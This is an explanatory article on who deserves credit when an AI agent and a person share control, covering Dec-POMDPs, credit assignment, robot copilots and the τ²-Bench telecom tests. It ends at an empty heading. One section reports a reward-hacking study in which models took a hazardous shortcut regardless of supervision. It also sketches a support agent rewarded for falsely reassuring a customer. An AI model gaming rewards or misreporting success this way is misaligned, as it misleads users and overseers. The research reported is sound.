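# Shared-control environments and the attribution of outcomes to an agent's choices

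## What is shared control, and why does it obscure who caused an outcome?

In a shared-control environment, an AI agent and at least one other actor can both change the state that decides the outcome. For example, a customer travelling abroad has no mobile data and calls the phone company, where an AI agent answers. Only the agent can change the company's database, and only the customer (the "user" in most of the literature) can operate the phone. To fix the problem reliably, the agent must enable roaming on the customer's line and the customer must switch off airplane mode. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) built longer versions of this repair into *τ²-Bench*, a test for support agents.

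Suppose that over many such calls, mobile data comes back at the following illustrative rates. None of the rates is 0 or 1, because sometimes one of the settings was already right, and sometimes the fault lies elsewhere.

| Who acts | Chance that mobile data works |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Agent only | 0.3 |
| User only | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 |

How much the agent contributes to a successful repair depends on what the user does. When the agent enables roaming, the chance of success rises by 0.2 if the user does nothing and by 0.4 if the user switches off airplane mode. Similarly, switching off airplane mode raises the chance by 0.4 if the agent does nothing and by 0.6 if the agent enables roaming. Together, the two acts raise it by 0.8, which is 0.2 more than the sum of their separate effects, and there is no obvious way to attribute that extra 0.2 to either party.

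### A model with two actors and one world

Most technical work on this problem uses terms from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. An agent is anything that chooses actions, so formal papers call the customer an agent too. The state is everything about the world that affects what happens next, which here includes the database entry and the phone's settings. An action is a choice available to an agent at one step. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. The reward is a number that scores the result, and training shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward.

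With a single actor who sees the whole state, this is a Markov decision process (MDP). If the actor sees only part of the state, it is a partially observable MDP (POMDP). Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman's *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) extended the model to several actors, each with its own partial view, as the decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP). Its parts, in the notation of Amato's *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), fit the phone repair as follows.

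| Component | Meaning | In the phone repair |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbb{I}$ | the actors | the agent and the user |
| $\mathbb{S}$ | the possible states, with probabilities for the starting state | database entry, phone settings, conversation so far |
| $\mathbb{A}_i$ | the actions open to actor $i$ | agent: enable roaming, look up the account, send a message; user: switch airplane mode, check the status bar, send a message |
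| $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$ | the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ turns state $s$ into $s'$ | the phone leaves airplane mode, and a signal may or may not return |
| $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ | one reward for the whole team | 1 if mobile data works, otherwise 0 |
| $\mathbb{O}_i$ | what actor $i$ can observe | agent: account record and the user's messages; user: the screen and the agent's messages |
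| $O(\mathbf{o},\mathbf{a},s')$ | the probability of each joint observation after an action | a status bar that sometimes lags behind the true connection |
| $\mathcal{H}$, $\gamma$ | the number of steps, and the discount on later reward | turns until the call ends; no discount |

Each actor follows a local policy, which maps its own history of actions and observations to its next action. The local policies together form the joint policy. In Amato's version all actors choose at the same time, whereas in τ²-Bench only one acts per turn. A turn-taking call still fits the general form if the party whose turn it isn't can only wait.

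The transition function and the reward both take the *joint* action as input. The definition doesn't specify each actor's share of the reward, which is why *QLLM* (2025), a paper on training teams of agents, describes the attribution of individual contributions as a central challenge in Dec-POMDPs. The single reward also assumes that all the actors want the same outcome. A customer who would rather have a refund than a working phone has a different reward from the agent's, and might leave airplane mode on deliberately. The right model for this case is a partially observable stochastic game, of which the Dec-POMDP is the special case with a common reward.

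Private views also make good teamwork very hard to compute. Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best joint policy over a limited number of steps is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, even with two actors, so no algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time. For example, with two actions and two possible observations per step, an actor can face 31 different observation histories over five steps. Each actor therefore has $2^{31}$ (about two billion) deterministic policies, and a pair has about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ joint policies. An evaluator who wants to compare a support agent's conduct with the best the team could have done will therefore seldom have that benchmark.

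### The other actor as part of the environment

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that a learner faces an ordinary decision process with stable probabilities as long as the other actors' policies stay fixed. In that case, we can drop the user from the list of actors and treat them like the phone network, as part of the environment that responds in ways the agent cannot fully predict. For example, if a fixed share $q$ of users switch off airplane mode, an agent that enables roaming succeeds with probability $0.3 + 0.6q$, and an agent that does nothing succeeds with probability $0.1 + 0.4q$.

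If the users change so that $q$ falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the agent's success rate falls from 0.84 to 0.42, although the agent behaves exactly as before. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states the general result that an actor's expected return can change even when its own policy and the objective environment do not. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and it invalidates the convergence guarantees of standard single-agent algorithms. The same change in users lowers the value of the agent's own act from 0.38 to 0.24, so even a fair comparison between acting and not acting holds only for the users it was made with.

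Treating the user as part of the environment also makes it harder to tell a bad network from an unhelpful user. Amato illustrates this with distributed Q-learning, an algorithm in which each actor remembers only the best result an action has ever brought, assuming that worse results were a teammate's mistakes. This would fail badly in the phone repair. One lucky call is enough for the learner to value enabling roaming at 1, but one call in ten succeeds when nobody does anything, so the learner soon values doing nothing at 1 too. Independent Q-learning avoids this error by averaging over what the users did, though its averages become outdated as soon as users change.

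Users do adapt, partly in response to the agent. Someone it has twice sent through pointless menus is less likely to follow a third instruction. Kim and colleagues show the effect of ignoring this kind of influence in a small two-player game. A learner that treated its opponent's learning as unaffected by its own actions got worse during training, while one that accounted for its effect on the opponent converged on a winning strategy.

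### Credit, reward hacking and responsibility

People ask who produced an outcome for different reasons, and the answers can diverge.

Whoever trains the agent needs to know which actions to reinforce, which is called the credit assignment problem. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) gives the example of an episode of fifty steps that receives a single number, with nothing to indicate which steps contributed to it. Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, that common training methods spread that number evenly, so one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. In a shared environment, someone other than the agent may have taken some of the decisive steps. If a user solves the airplane-mode problem unaided, the agent is still rewarded for whatever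 it said at the time.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, define reward hacking as exploiting a badly specified objective to get high reward without meeting the intended goal. They put language models into small grid worlds that keep two scores, an observed reward and a hidden one that measures what the designer wanted. In one world, a shortcut leads through a hazardous area, and a supervisor is sometimes present. All four models they tested without further training took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden one. When they trained smaller models directly on the observed reward, the gap between the two scores widened, and finer credit assignment did not close it.

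That last result should not be surprising. Imagine a support agent whose reward depends on the customer's word that the phone works. The agent says it should be fine now, the customer politely agrees and hangs up, and the phone is still dead. A perfect credit assignment method would correctly identify the reassuring sentence as the step that earned the reward, and training would produce more such sentences. (In τ²-Bench the reward depends on the simulated phone's actual state, which closes this particular hole.)

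In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) distinguish responsibility from causation and from credit assignment, which aims to speed up learning. Causation concerns which actions were critical to a particular outcome, while responsibility concerns the extent to which each actor is answerable for it. They also note an older distinction between responsibility and blame, in which blame depends on what the actor believed at the time. If a customer wipes their phone because the agent told them to, the customer's action was critical to the outcome, but few people would hold the customer responsible.

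### What makes attribution hard

Five features of shared environments cause most of the trouble, and the phone repair can display every one of them.

- Both acts can be necessary. With roaming barred and airplane mode on, each party can truthfully claim that the repair would have failed without them.
- Either act can be sufficient. If each change makes the phone register with the network afresh, then undoing one of them makes no difference, and neither party seems to have mattered.
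- One actor may react to the other. The user switches off airplane mode because the agent asked.
- Actions may be hidden. The user restarts the phone and never mentions it.
- Chance plays a part. The local network recovers halfway through the call.

Even careful definitions of cause can give questionable results when one agent reacts to another. Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss an old puzzle in which a bodyguard puts an antidote into a man's coffee, and an assassin then poisons the coffee only *because* the antidote is there. The man survives. A leading definition counts the antidote as a cause of his survival because the poison would have killed him without it, even though there would have been no poison if the bodyguard hadn't added the antidote.

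Zhang proves that hidden information can leave even the *sign* of an actor's contribution undetermined. Suppose an agent enables roaming only when an account carries a certain flag, which is the case in exactly half of all calls, and the transcripts omit the flag. Every call succeeds. If the flagged calls would have failed without roaming and the others would have succeeded either way, enabling roaming helps by 1/2 on average. If the flagged calls would have succeeded anyway and roaming would have made the others fail, it harms by the same amount. The transcripts are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them can't show whether roaming helps or harms.

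It is also unfair to judge an action by its result alone when the agent can see only part of the environment. Zhang distinguishes three cases: an agent that had enough information and chose badly, one that lacked a fact no available action could have revealed, and one that rightly used a turn to gather information. According to the survey, most current credit assignment methods do not distinguish between these cases.

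Even when everyone sees everything, chance limits how reliably an outcome can be connected to an agent's choices. The table below sorts two imaginary populations of 100 calls by what would restore that connection.

| What restores mobile data | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is necessary, it returns anyway | 10 | 10 |
| The agent's act, but not the user's | 20 | 0 |
| The user's act, but not the agent's | 40 | 20 |
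| Either act | 0 | 20 |
| Only both acts together | 20 | 40 |
| Nothing helps | 10 | 10 |

Both populations yield exactly the success rates given at the beginning, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, so even an experiment that assigned the acts at random could not tell A from B. But when both parties acted and the data came back, the chance that both acts were necessary is 20 in 90 in population A and 40 in 90 in population B. Triantafyllou and colleagues make the same point about the Dec-POMDP. It gives the probabilities of what might have followed a different action, but does not determine what *would* have followed in a particular call. Several causal models can match the same Dec-POMDP and imply different outcomes for that call, so an analyst needs further assumptions to choose among them.

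### Dual, shared and traded control

Barres and colleagues call their setting a "dual-control environment" because two actors, agent and user, each have tools that change the world. Control engineers have used "dual control" since around 1960 to mean something else, the two jobs of a single controller. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts Feldbaum's observation that a controller facing an uncertain process must steer it while also probing it to steer better later. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes the tension between these jobs, since too much probing spoils control and too little spoils learning. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) equates the idea with what machine learning now calls Bayesian reinforcement learning. A support agent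 that asks for the status bar reading before it changes anything is doing dual control in the older sense, even if the customer can change nothing.

Robotics researchers define "shared control" in different ways. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, quote Sheridan and Verplank's classic distinction, in which control is shared when human and computer are active at the same time and traded when they are active at different times. A driver and a lane-keeping system share control when both turn the wheel, while an autopilot trades control when it hands the aircraft back to the pilot. Abbink and colleagues exclude traded control from their definition of shared control. They also require a task that either party could do alone under ideal circumstances, so the phone repair would not qualify. Other papers use the term more broadly. *Natural Gradient Shared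 Control* (2020) treats switching between human and robot as one form of shared control, alongside ways of blending their commands. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, find so much overlap in practice that they use "shared control" and "shared autonomy" interchangeably. The broader definition is more useful for attribution because all of these schemes leave two actors able to change the state.

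Control is traded when one party hands full control to the other. In the phone repair, the parties take turns but don't trade control, because the agent keeps the database and the customer keeps the phone. When control is traded, a record of who held it at each moment can badly mislead about who caused an outcome, because whoever takes over inherits the current state. If an automated car drifts towards a barrier and returns control one second before the crash, the record will show the driver in control at impact, even though the drift began under automation. Abbink and colleagues see a place for trading control where the person has enough time to re-engage and respond.

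## How do a person and a robot share the controls?

When a person and a robot steer at the same time, some rule has to turn their two commands into one movement. Roboticists call this arbitration. The rule determines how much each party's decision affects the movement, and how easily anyone can later work out what each party decided.

### Blending two commands

The simplest rule is a weighted average:

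$$u = \alpha\,u_{\text{assistant}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{person}}$$

Here $u$ is the command that the car or robot carries out, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the assistant's weight. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang et al., 2026) used $\alpha = 0.8$ in simulated driving lessons. At that weight, if the learner steers 10° left and the assistant 5° right, the car steers $0.8 \times 5 - 0.2 \times 10 = 2$° right. Neither party chose this angle, but we can calculate the learner's contribution exactly. If the learner had held the wheel straight, the car would have steered 4° right, so their steering moved it 2° to the left.

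The outcome is harder to divide up. Suppose that $\alpha = 0.5$ and there is a barrier straight ahead. The driver steers 10° left to avoid it, the assistant steers 10° right, and the average takes the car into the barrier. Either command would have been safe on its own, so the averaging rule, which an engineer chose long before, best explains the crash. The car would avoid this particular crash if it instead followed the assistant's command with probability $\alpha$ and the driver's otherwise, but it might then switch between them from one moment to the next.

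Fixed weights are also crude. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, studied what users consider good arbitration and concluded that it should depend on context, including the robot's confidence in itself and in the user. *Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles* (2025) gives one such rule. Over a short period, the controller multiplies the driver's steering input by its own and adds up the products. A positive total means both have been steering the same way, and the automation's weight rises. A negative total means they disagree, and the driver's weight dominates. The automation therefore has the most authority when its input most resembles the driver's, which is also when it's hardest to tell whether the automation's input made any difference.

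A driver and an automated system can share control by both exerting force on the steering wheel, whose position steers the car. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) describes designs in which a motor imitates a spring that pulls the wheel towards the angle the automation has computed. If the spring is very stiff, the driver cannot overpower it and the car effectively steers itself, and if it is very loose, the driver gets little help. In *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), a system for teaching advanced driving, the driver's and motor's torques add up on the wheel. At the highest assistance level, the motor also generates a torque meant to cancel the driver's, so the driver could push hard without affecting the steering.

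The wheel's angle alone doesn't show who turned it. Drivers can relax and let the motor steer, stiffen their arms against it, or actively give way, and an investigator would need torque measurements to tell these apart. Drivers sometimes complain of fighting the system. Abbink and colleagues recount an experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie in which guidance improved lane following by at least 30%, but drivers who had to leave the lane to avoid objects hit more of them with guidance than without. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) found that the more the steering torques conflicted, the less drivers felt that the car understood them.

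### What a copilot adds to a pilot

An assistant can also start from the person's command and change it only if the command is bad enough. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an assistant of this kind for Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. They called the player the pilot and the assistant the copilot, and many later studies have kept the names and the game.

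The copilot received the craft's motion and the pilot's command as inputs, but not the position of the flags. It learned by trial and error to estimate the value of each of six possible actions. At every step it discarded the actions whose value fell too far below the best, as determined by a tolerance setting, and carried out whichever remaining action was closest to the pilot's command. If the worst action is worth 0 and the best is worth 10, a tolerance of 0.6 keeps every action worth at least 4. At a tolerance of 0 the copilot always takes the action it rates highest, and at 1 it always follows the pilot's command.

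Most of the experiments used simulated pilots. The "laggy" pilot was a trained expert that had to repeat its previous action 85% of the time, to imitate slow reactions. The last column below shows all other outcomes, including landings in the wrong place and games that ran out of time.

| Who flew | Landed between the flags | Crashed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy pilot alone | 15.0% | 75.0% | 10.0% |
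| Copilot alone | 2.6% | 15.6% | 81.8% |
| Both | 28.7% | 18.6% | 52.7% |

Adding the copilot to the pilot raised the success rate by 13.7 percentage points and cut crashes by 56.4. Adding the pilot to the copilot raised success by 26.1 points and crashes by 3. Roughly speaking, the copilot kept the craft from crashing and the pilot supplied the destination. The team's success rate also exceeds the sum of the two solo rates by 11.1 points. If an uncontrolled craft never lands between the flags, this is a joint gain like the extra 0.2 in the phone repair. (Reddy and colleagues did not report how an uncontrolled craft fares.)

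A weakness of this comparison is that the second and third rows use different copilots. One trained with a pilot that did nothing and the other with the laggy pilot, and they trained with different tolerances. In a further test, Reddy and colleagues took the copilot that had trained with the laggy pilot and paired it with the pilot that did nothing. It succeeded in none of 100 games. That test is a better measure of what the team loses without its pilot, although a copilot that had learned to rely on a partner was likely to do badly without one.

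Twelve people then played an easier version of the game. Each landed more often and crashed less often with the copilot than alone. The teams of person and copilot landed more often than the copilot alone but also crashed more often, so whether adding a person helped depends on how landings are weighed against crashes.

A smaller trial with four people used a real quadrotor, which had to land on a pad with its camera pointing at a chosen object. People gave commands at a steady rate when they flew alone. With the copilot, they turned the camera first and then let the copilot do the flying. People behave differently when they have help, so their solo performance is a poor guide to what they contribute to a team.

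### The same pilot with a different copilot

Reddy and colleagues also paired simulated pilots with copilots that had trained with other pilots. One of them, the "sensor" pilot, fired its side thrusters towards the landing site but ignored gravity and never used the main engine. It succeeded in 46% of games with the copilot that had trained with it, but in none with the copilot that had trained with the laggy pilot. An evaluator who saw only the second team might reasonably have concluded that the pilot was incapable of succeeding.

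Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, found an even larger effect with a different method. Their copilot adds a correction to the person's command:

$$a = a_{\text{person}} + a_{\text{correction}}$$

Training keeps the corrections as small as possible while keeping the team above a minimum score on goals that don't depend on the destination, mainly avoiding crashes. The person is meant to decide everything about where to go. The correction is a separate number that the system can log at every step, which also helps with attribution.

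In a simulated quadrotor task, a "noisy" pilot that took random actions half the time did as follows.

| Copilot | Reached the target | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 21.2% |
| Trained with the noisy pilot | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Trained with a laggy pilot | 0.8% | 7.5% |

The mismatched copilot stabilised the drone so strongly that it prevented most crashes but also nearly all successes. The pilot's policy was the same in all three rows. As in the phone repair, a measured contribution holds only for the partner it was measured with.

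For their tests with people, Schaff and Walter trained the copilot with imitations of real novices. They also gave the 16 Lunar Lander players a placebo, a copilot whose correction was always zero, and didn't tell them which copilot was which. The placebo rules out the explanation that people simply fly better when they think they have help. Players succeeded significantly more often with the real copilot, averaging 90%, and rated it as more consistent than the placebo.

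### Help only when it is needed

McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, objected that copilots like these are constantly involved. Their Interventional Diffusion Assistance (IDA) leaves the pilot's command alone unless the copilot's action has a higher expected value *for every goal the pilot might have*. Their version of Lunar Lander had nine possible landing sites. If the copilot's action was better for eight of them and worse for the ninth, IDA kept the pilot's command, since the pilot might be heading for the ninth. The copilot overrides only actions that look like mistakes whatever the pilot is trying to do, such as one that would flip the craft over.

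Eight people played the game in three conditions without knowing which was which. In the second, the same kind of copilot modified every command.

| Who flew | Landed at the goal | Landed elsewhere | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 14.0% | 0.2% | 85.8% | 0.0% |
| Person with constant copilot | 68.2% | 14.4% | 3.6% | 13.8% |
| Person with IDA | 91.7% | 0.0% | 8.2% | 0.1% |

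With the constant copilot, 28.2% of games ended in the wrong place or ran out of time. The constant assistance was probably responsible for the wrong landings, even though only the player could see the right site, because the same players almost never landed at the wrong one with IDA. The players also felt about as much in control of the craft's path with IDA as when flying alone, and more than with the constant copilot.

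McMahan and colleagues did not test a copilot playing these games alone, so the table shows how much assistance helped the players but not how much the copilot's performance depended on them. Their method gives a clear record of whose action the craft carried out at each step, though such a record can mislead about causes, as it can in traded control. The method also depends on accurate value estimates, which came from an expert agent trained in simulation. Where the estimates are wrong, the copilot may override a good command.

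### Assistron and the feeling of control

The copilots above were small networks trained for one game or vehicle. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead used an existing vision-language-action (VLA) model unchanged. This is a large model that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. The model moves the arm towards an object, and the person takes over with a joystick for the delicate work of grasping and releasing, where such models often fail. The handover occurs when a wrist camera indicates that contact is near and the model is about to open or close the gripper. The person can also step in at any time by moving the joystick.

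The model continues to help while the person is steering. The system treats the joystick command as an uncertain measurement of the movement the person intends, and generates a movement that is close to that command and plausible under the model. In a separate test, this produced shorter paths than simply averaging the person's command with the model's movement. Averaging can work badly when several movements are reasonable and the model picks one that conflicts with the person's, much as in the barrier example.

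Seventeen able-bodied novices used the robot to rearrange a table to match a picture. They had seven minutes to complete five subtasks, including putting a grape in a drawer and a pen in a cup.

| Method | Subtasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| VLA model with spoken instructions | 13.7% | ran out of time |
| Joystick only | 96.3% | 305.9 s |
| Assistron | 91.3% | 324.5 s |

Assistron was far better than the VLA model, but slightly slower and less successful than a person with a joystick. However, participants were active for only 56.5% of the time, including the time they spent speaking, and reported less mental and physical work than with the joystick. The model's contribution is minus 5 percentage points if we measure it by completed subtasks, but clearly positive if we measure it by workload. The VLA model's 13.7% is not really a solo score, because a person was still telling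 it what to do.

Time in control is an equally unreliable measure. In one run, the model picked up the pen, failed to locate the cup, and started to let go. The user took over and guided the pen to the cup. This intervention took up a small part of the session, but the subtask would have failed without it.

Participants rated Assistron lower than the joystick on the questionnaire items "Trust" and "Wanted", which Song and colleagues interpret as some loss of trust and direct agency. This loss may depend on the design. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) assigned 30 people to operate a pair of robot arms with no assistance, assistance triggered by the geometry of the task, or assistance triggered by signs of frustration or fatigue. Average ratings of overall control were 5.8, 6.5 and 7.4 out of 10. The differences are only suggestive with ten people per group,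 but here the average ratings of control were higher with assistance.

Oddly, participants reported feeling more in control when a machine sometimes moved one of the robot arms for them. Presumably they were partly rating how well the task went. Some also missed the on-screen messages announcing assistance, which led to minor conflicts over the controls. Operators' accounts of what they did are therefore not a reliable guide to what the assistant did.

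### When help today causes failure tomorrow

Assistance can change a person's ability, which all of these comparisons treat as fixed. Suppose a student turns 10° the wrong way into a bend while an assistant with a weight of 0.8 turns 10° the right way. The car turns 6° the right way and gets round. Srivastava and colleagues point out that assisted students may credit the good result to their own incorrect input. If this student later takes the same bend alone and leaves the track, the log will correctly show that the assistant was off, even though the student may have learned the mistake because of earlier assistance.

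Their method, Proximal State Nudging, tries to prevent this by estimating where practice would be most useful. For each state $s$, it compares the reward a student can expect with and without help:

$$\text{learnability}(s) = \mathbb{E}[\text{reward from } s \text{ with help}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{reward from } s \text{ alone}]$$

The gap is small where the student needs no help and where help makes little difference. The planner guides the student towards states with a large gap, while still giving weight to doing the task well. The full algorithm also reduces assistance in those states, so the student can see the effects of their own actions.

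Sixty people took part in two simulated driving studies, half in racing and half in parallel parking. They first drove unassisted, then practised with ordinary blending, with the new method, or alone. Afterwards, they drove unassisted again.

In racing, the new method improved unassisted lap times about five times as much as blending did, and drivers using it had roughly half as many collisions during practice as those who practised alone. In parking, it helped more than seven times as much as blending when the car started at an unfamiliar angle. But practising alone improved lap times the most, and blending was the safest way to practise parking.

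Srivastava and colleagues present this as a remedy for skill atrophy, but the studies lasted about an hour and mostly involved students learning something new. They show that heavy blending can slow learning, but they are weaker evidence about whether experienced operators lose skills over months or years. In 2011, Abbink, Mulder and Boer had already listed skill retention as an open question about force feedback.

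Assistance complicates attribution even if it only slows learning. Someone who drives badly after ten assisted lessons may be worse than they would have been after ten lessons alone, and the difference is partly an effect of the assistant. To estimate that effect, an evaluator needs a comparison group that practised without help, as in these studies, because even a detailed record of the final drive doesn't show how the person would have driven after practising alone.

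## How can a test separate the agent's contribution from the user's?

The Lunar Lander studies estimated a copilot's contribution by running the game with and without the copilot. Customer-service agents allow a similar comparison between runs of the same task with and without a user. Barres and colleagues built this comparison into τ²-Bench, which they released in June 2025.

### How τ²-Bench builds and marks a task

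A language model plays the user in the benchmark. In the airline and retail tasks, which come from an older test called τ-bench, the user can only talk. In the telecom tasks, the agent has 13 tools for looking up and changing customer records in a database. The user has 30 tools for inspecting and adjusting a simulated phone, whose settings are in a separate database. The agent sees the user's messages but not the user's tool calls.

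Each telecom task combines several small faults, such as airplane mode being on or a data allowance having run out. Every fault comes with code to create it, repair it, and check for the desired result. A program combined faults from 15 groups into 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them, with two to nine faults each. The program also confirmed that each task stays unsolved until all the listed repairs are done. This largely rules out two of the problems in the phone repair, lucky recoveries and pairs of acts where either act alone would have been enough.

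In one task, a user's phone has no service because airplane mode is on and the SIM card has come loose. The user must fix both, since the agent has no tool that can access the phone. In a successful run that Barres and colleagues published, the agent's only tool call was to look up the customer's account. The agent would get no credit if it were scored by a log of who changed what. It gets full credit on the benchmark because a program checks only whether the phone is connected at the end.

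Giving the agent full credit is reasonable if the simulated user follows its instructions, which allow it to use a tool only when the agent has asked. A user following them would not have reseated the SIM card unprompted. But the final check doesn't verify that the user followed them, so if the user had known about SIM cards and reseated theirs unasked, an agent that contributed nothing would also have passed.

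### Three versions of the same task

To find out why agents fail, Barres and colleagues ran the telecom tasks in three conditions.

| Condition | Who operates the phone | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Default | the simulated user | find the repairs and guide the user through them |
| No user | the agent | find the repairs and carry them out |
| Oracle plan | the simulated user | guide the user through a list of repairs it already has |

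The difference between the default and no-user scores is meant to isolate the drop in performance from working through another person. The difference between the default and oracle-plan scores is meant to isolate the drop from having to work out what to do.

At launch, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks in the default condition, compared with 74% of retail and 56% of airline tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 42% of telecom tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%. GPT-4.1 did 18 percentage points worse with a user than without one, and o4-mini did 25 points worse, so their scores without a user were about 52% and 67%.

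It's tempting to conclude that o4-mini was worse at working with people. But it also had more to lose. Suppose that finding the repairs and guiding the user are independent hurdles, so that

$$\text{default score} = \text{no-user score} \times \text{chance of guiding the user successfully}$$

The chance of guiding the user is then nearly the same for both models: $0.34/0.52 \approx 65\%$ for GPT-4.1 and $0.42/0.67 \approx 63\%$ for o4-mini. Whether the models differ in this skill depends on whether we subtract the scores or divide them, and the experiment doesn't show which method is right.

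The gap also varied with task length, from 30 to 40 points on short tasks to under 20 on long ones. Agents did poorly on tasks of more than seven actions when working alone, and solved almost none of them with a user. Their scores therefore had less room to fall on long tasks, so the smaller gap doesn't show that they coordinated better.

Giving the agent the list of repairs (the oracle plan) helped both models, but it helped o4-mini more than GPT-4.1. A more detailed troubleshooting guide slightly improved the default and no-user scores but reduced the oracle-plan scores. Barres and colleagues suspect that the guide confused agents that already had the answer. If so, the oracle-plan condition doesn't fully separate reasoning from communication.

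The gap that Barres and colleagues found has since essentially closed, at least with the simulated users that leading laboratories ran. In 2026, these laboratories reported telecom scores of about 99% for their best models. Since no score can exceed 100%, the presence of a user can lower such a model's score on this test by at most about one point.

### What else changes when the user is gone

Removing the user eliminates the need to communicate, but it also changes what the agent sees. In the SIM card task, the simulated user ran a network check that showed airplane mode was on and the SIM card was invalid. The user told the agent about airplane mode and the missing signal but left out the SIM card. The agent had to get the user to turn off airplane mode and run another check before it learned about the SIM card. In the no-user version, the agent ran the check itself and saw both faults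 immediately.

The default score therefore includes the effect of the user's incomplete report. The agent without a user started with a written ticket that summarised the problem and stated what would count as success. It also never had to show that it would ask about the SIM card, though a good agent arguably should. Some of the 18 or 25 points may reflect the better information in the ticket rather than any weakness in guiding people.

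The no-user condition hands the customer's tools to the agent, so it measures how well the agent could do the whole job. This differs from the "agent only" row in the phone repair, where the customer leaves the phone alone and the agent would fail every task that has a fault on the phone. To find out how much the agent adds to the user's own efforts, an evaluator would also need to test a user with no agent, or with one that gives no useful advice. None of the three conditions includes such a test.

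### When the simulated user makes mistakes

A simulated user can also make the task impossible. Barres and colleagues took 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the user and the agent, and had two people review each one for mistakes by the user. They called a mistake critical if it prevented the agent from completing the task.

| Domain | Conversations reviewed | User errors | Critical user errors |
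|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

In one retail conversation, the user confirmed a change to an order and hung up in the same message, so the agent had no chance to make it. The benchmark counts this as the agent's failure. If 12% of retail conversations go wrong this way, even a perfect agent would score only about 88%. In telecom, all eight errors came from users who hung up before the agent had transferred them. Three critical errors in 50 conversations give only a rough estimate, but user errors of this kind probably explain only part of the original 18-point drop.

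Barres and colleagues credited the lower error rate in telecom to the simulated user's tools, which limit what it can do and tie its reports to the state of the phone. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent, had seven models play the user, and scored the user separately. A user passed only if it met every applicable criterion drawn from its instructions, including the rule not to volunteer information. All seven models did worst in telecom by this standard. The two audits used different simulators and grading methods, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the later results show that having tools doesn't guarantee that a simulated user will follow its instructions.

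| Model playing the user | Telecom tasks GPT-5.5 solved | Calls in which the user followed all its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 96.5% | 71.1% |
| Sonnet-4-6 | 94.7% | 47.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma-31B | 91.2% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 89.5% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemma-26B | 83.3% | 58.8% |

The agent was the same in every row, yet its score ranged from 83% to 97%. Each task ran only once per user, so the smaller differences may be noise. A high score is also weak evidence of how well the user followed its instructions. The agent scored the same with Sonnet-4-6 as the user as it did with GPT-4.1-mini, although Sonnet broke its instructions about twice as often. In 39.7% of all telecom runs, or more than two in five of the successful ones, the agent passed and the user broke at least one instruction.

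The users' most common violation was giving information too early, for example opening the call with a name and phone number the agent hadn't asked for. This barely changed the success rate, but in successful runs the agent made about one fewer tool call. An agent trained with such users gets less practice at finding things out.

In one of the stranger violations, a simulated user said it was turning off airplane mode and then claimed to have waited a bit, but it never used the tool, so the phone stayed in airplane mode. The run still succeeded, but if it had failed, someone reading only the messages might have blamed the agent for a bad diagnosis.

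Jain and Sandhu used a language model to judge the users, and it missed some errors. In 23 of the 54 telecom runs where tool records showed that the user had skipped a necessary repair, the judge passed the user on every criterion. Checking tool records is more reliable, but there are none to check when the user only talks.

Longer tasks give a simulator more opportunities to go wrong. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) divided users' requests into separate pieces of information and measured how often simulators produced a fully valid conversation. The best simulator, UserLM-2.0, did so in 23.6% of conversations with six pieces and 12.6% with seven. All earlier simulators were below 1% at both lengths. The criteria included sounding natural, so many of the invalid conversations could still be fair tests of an agent. But evaluators should be most suspicious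 of the simulated user in long tasks, which agents also fail most often.

### How simulated users compare with people

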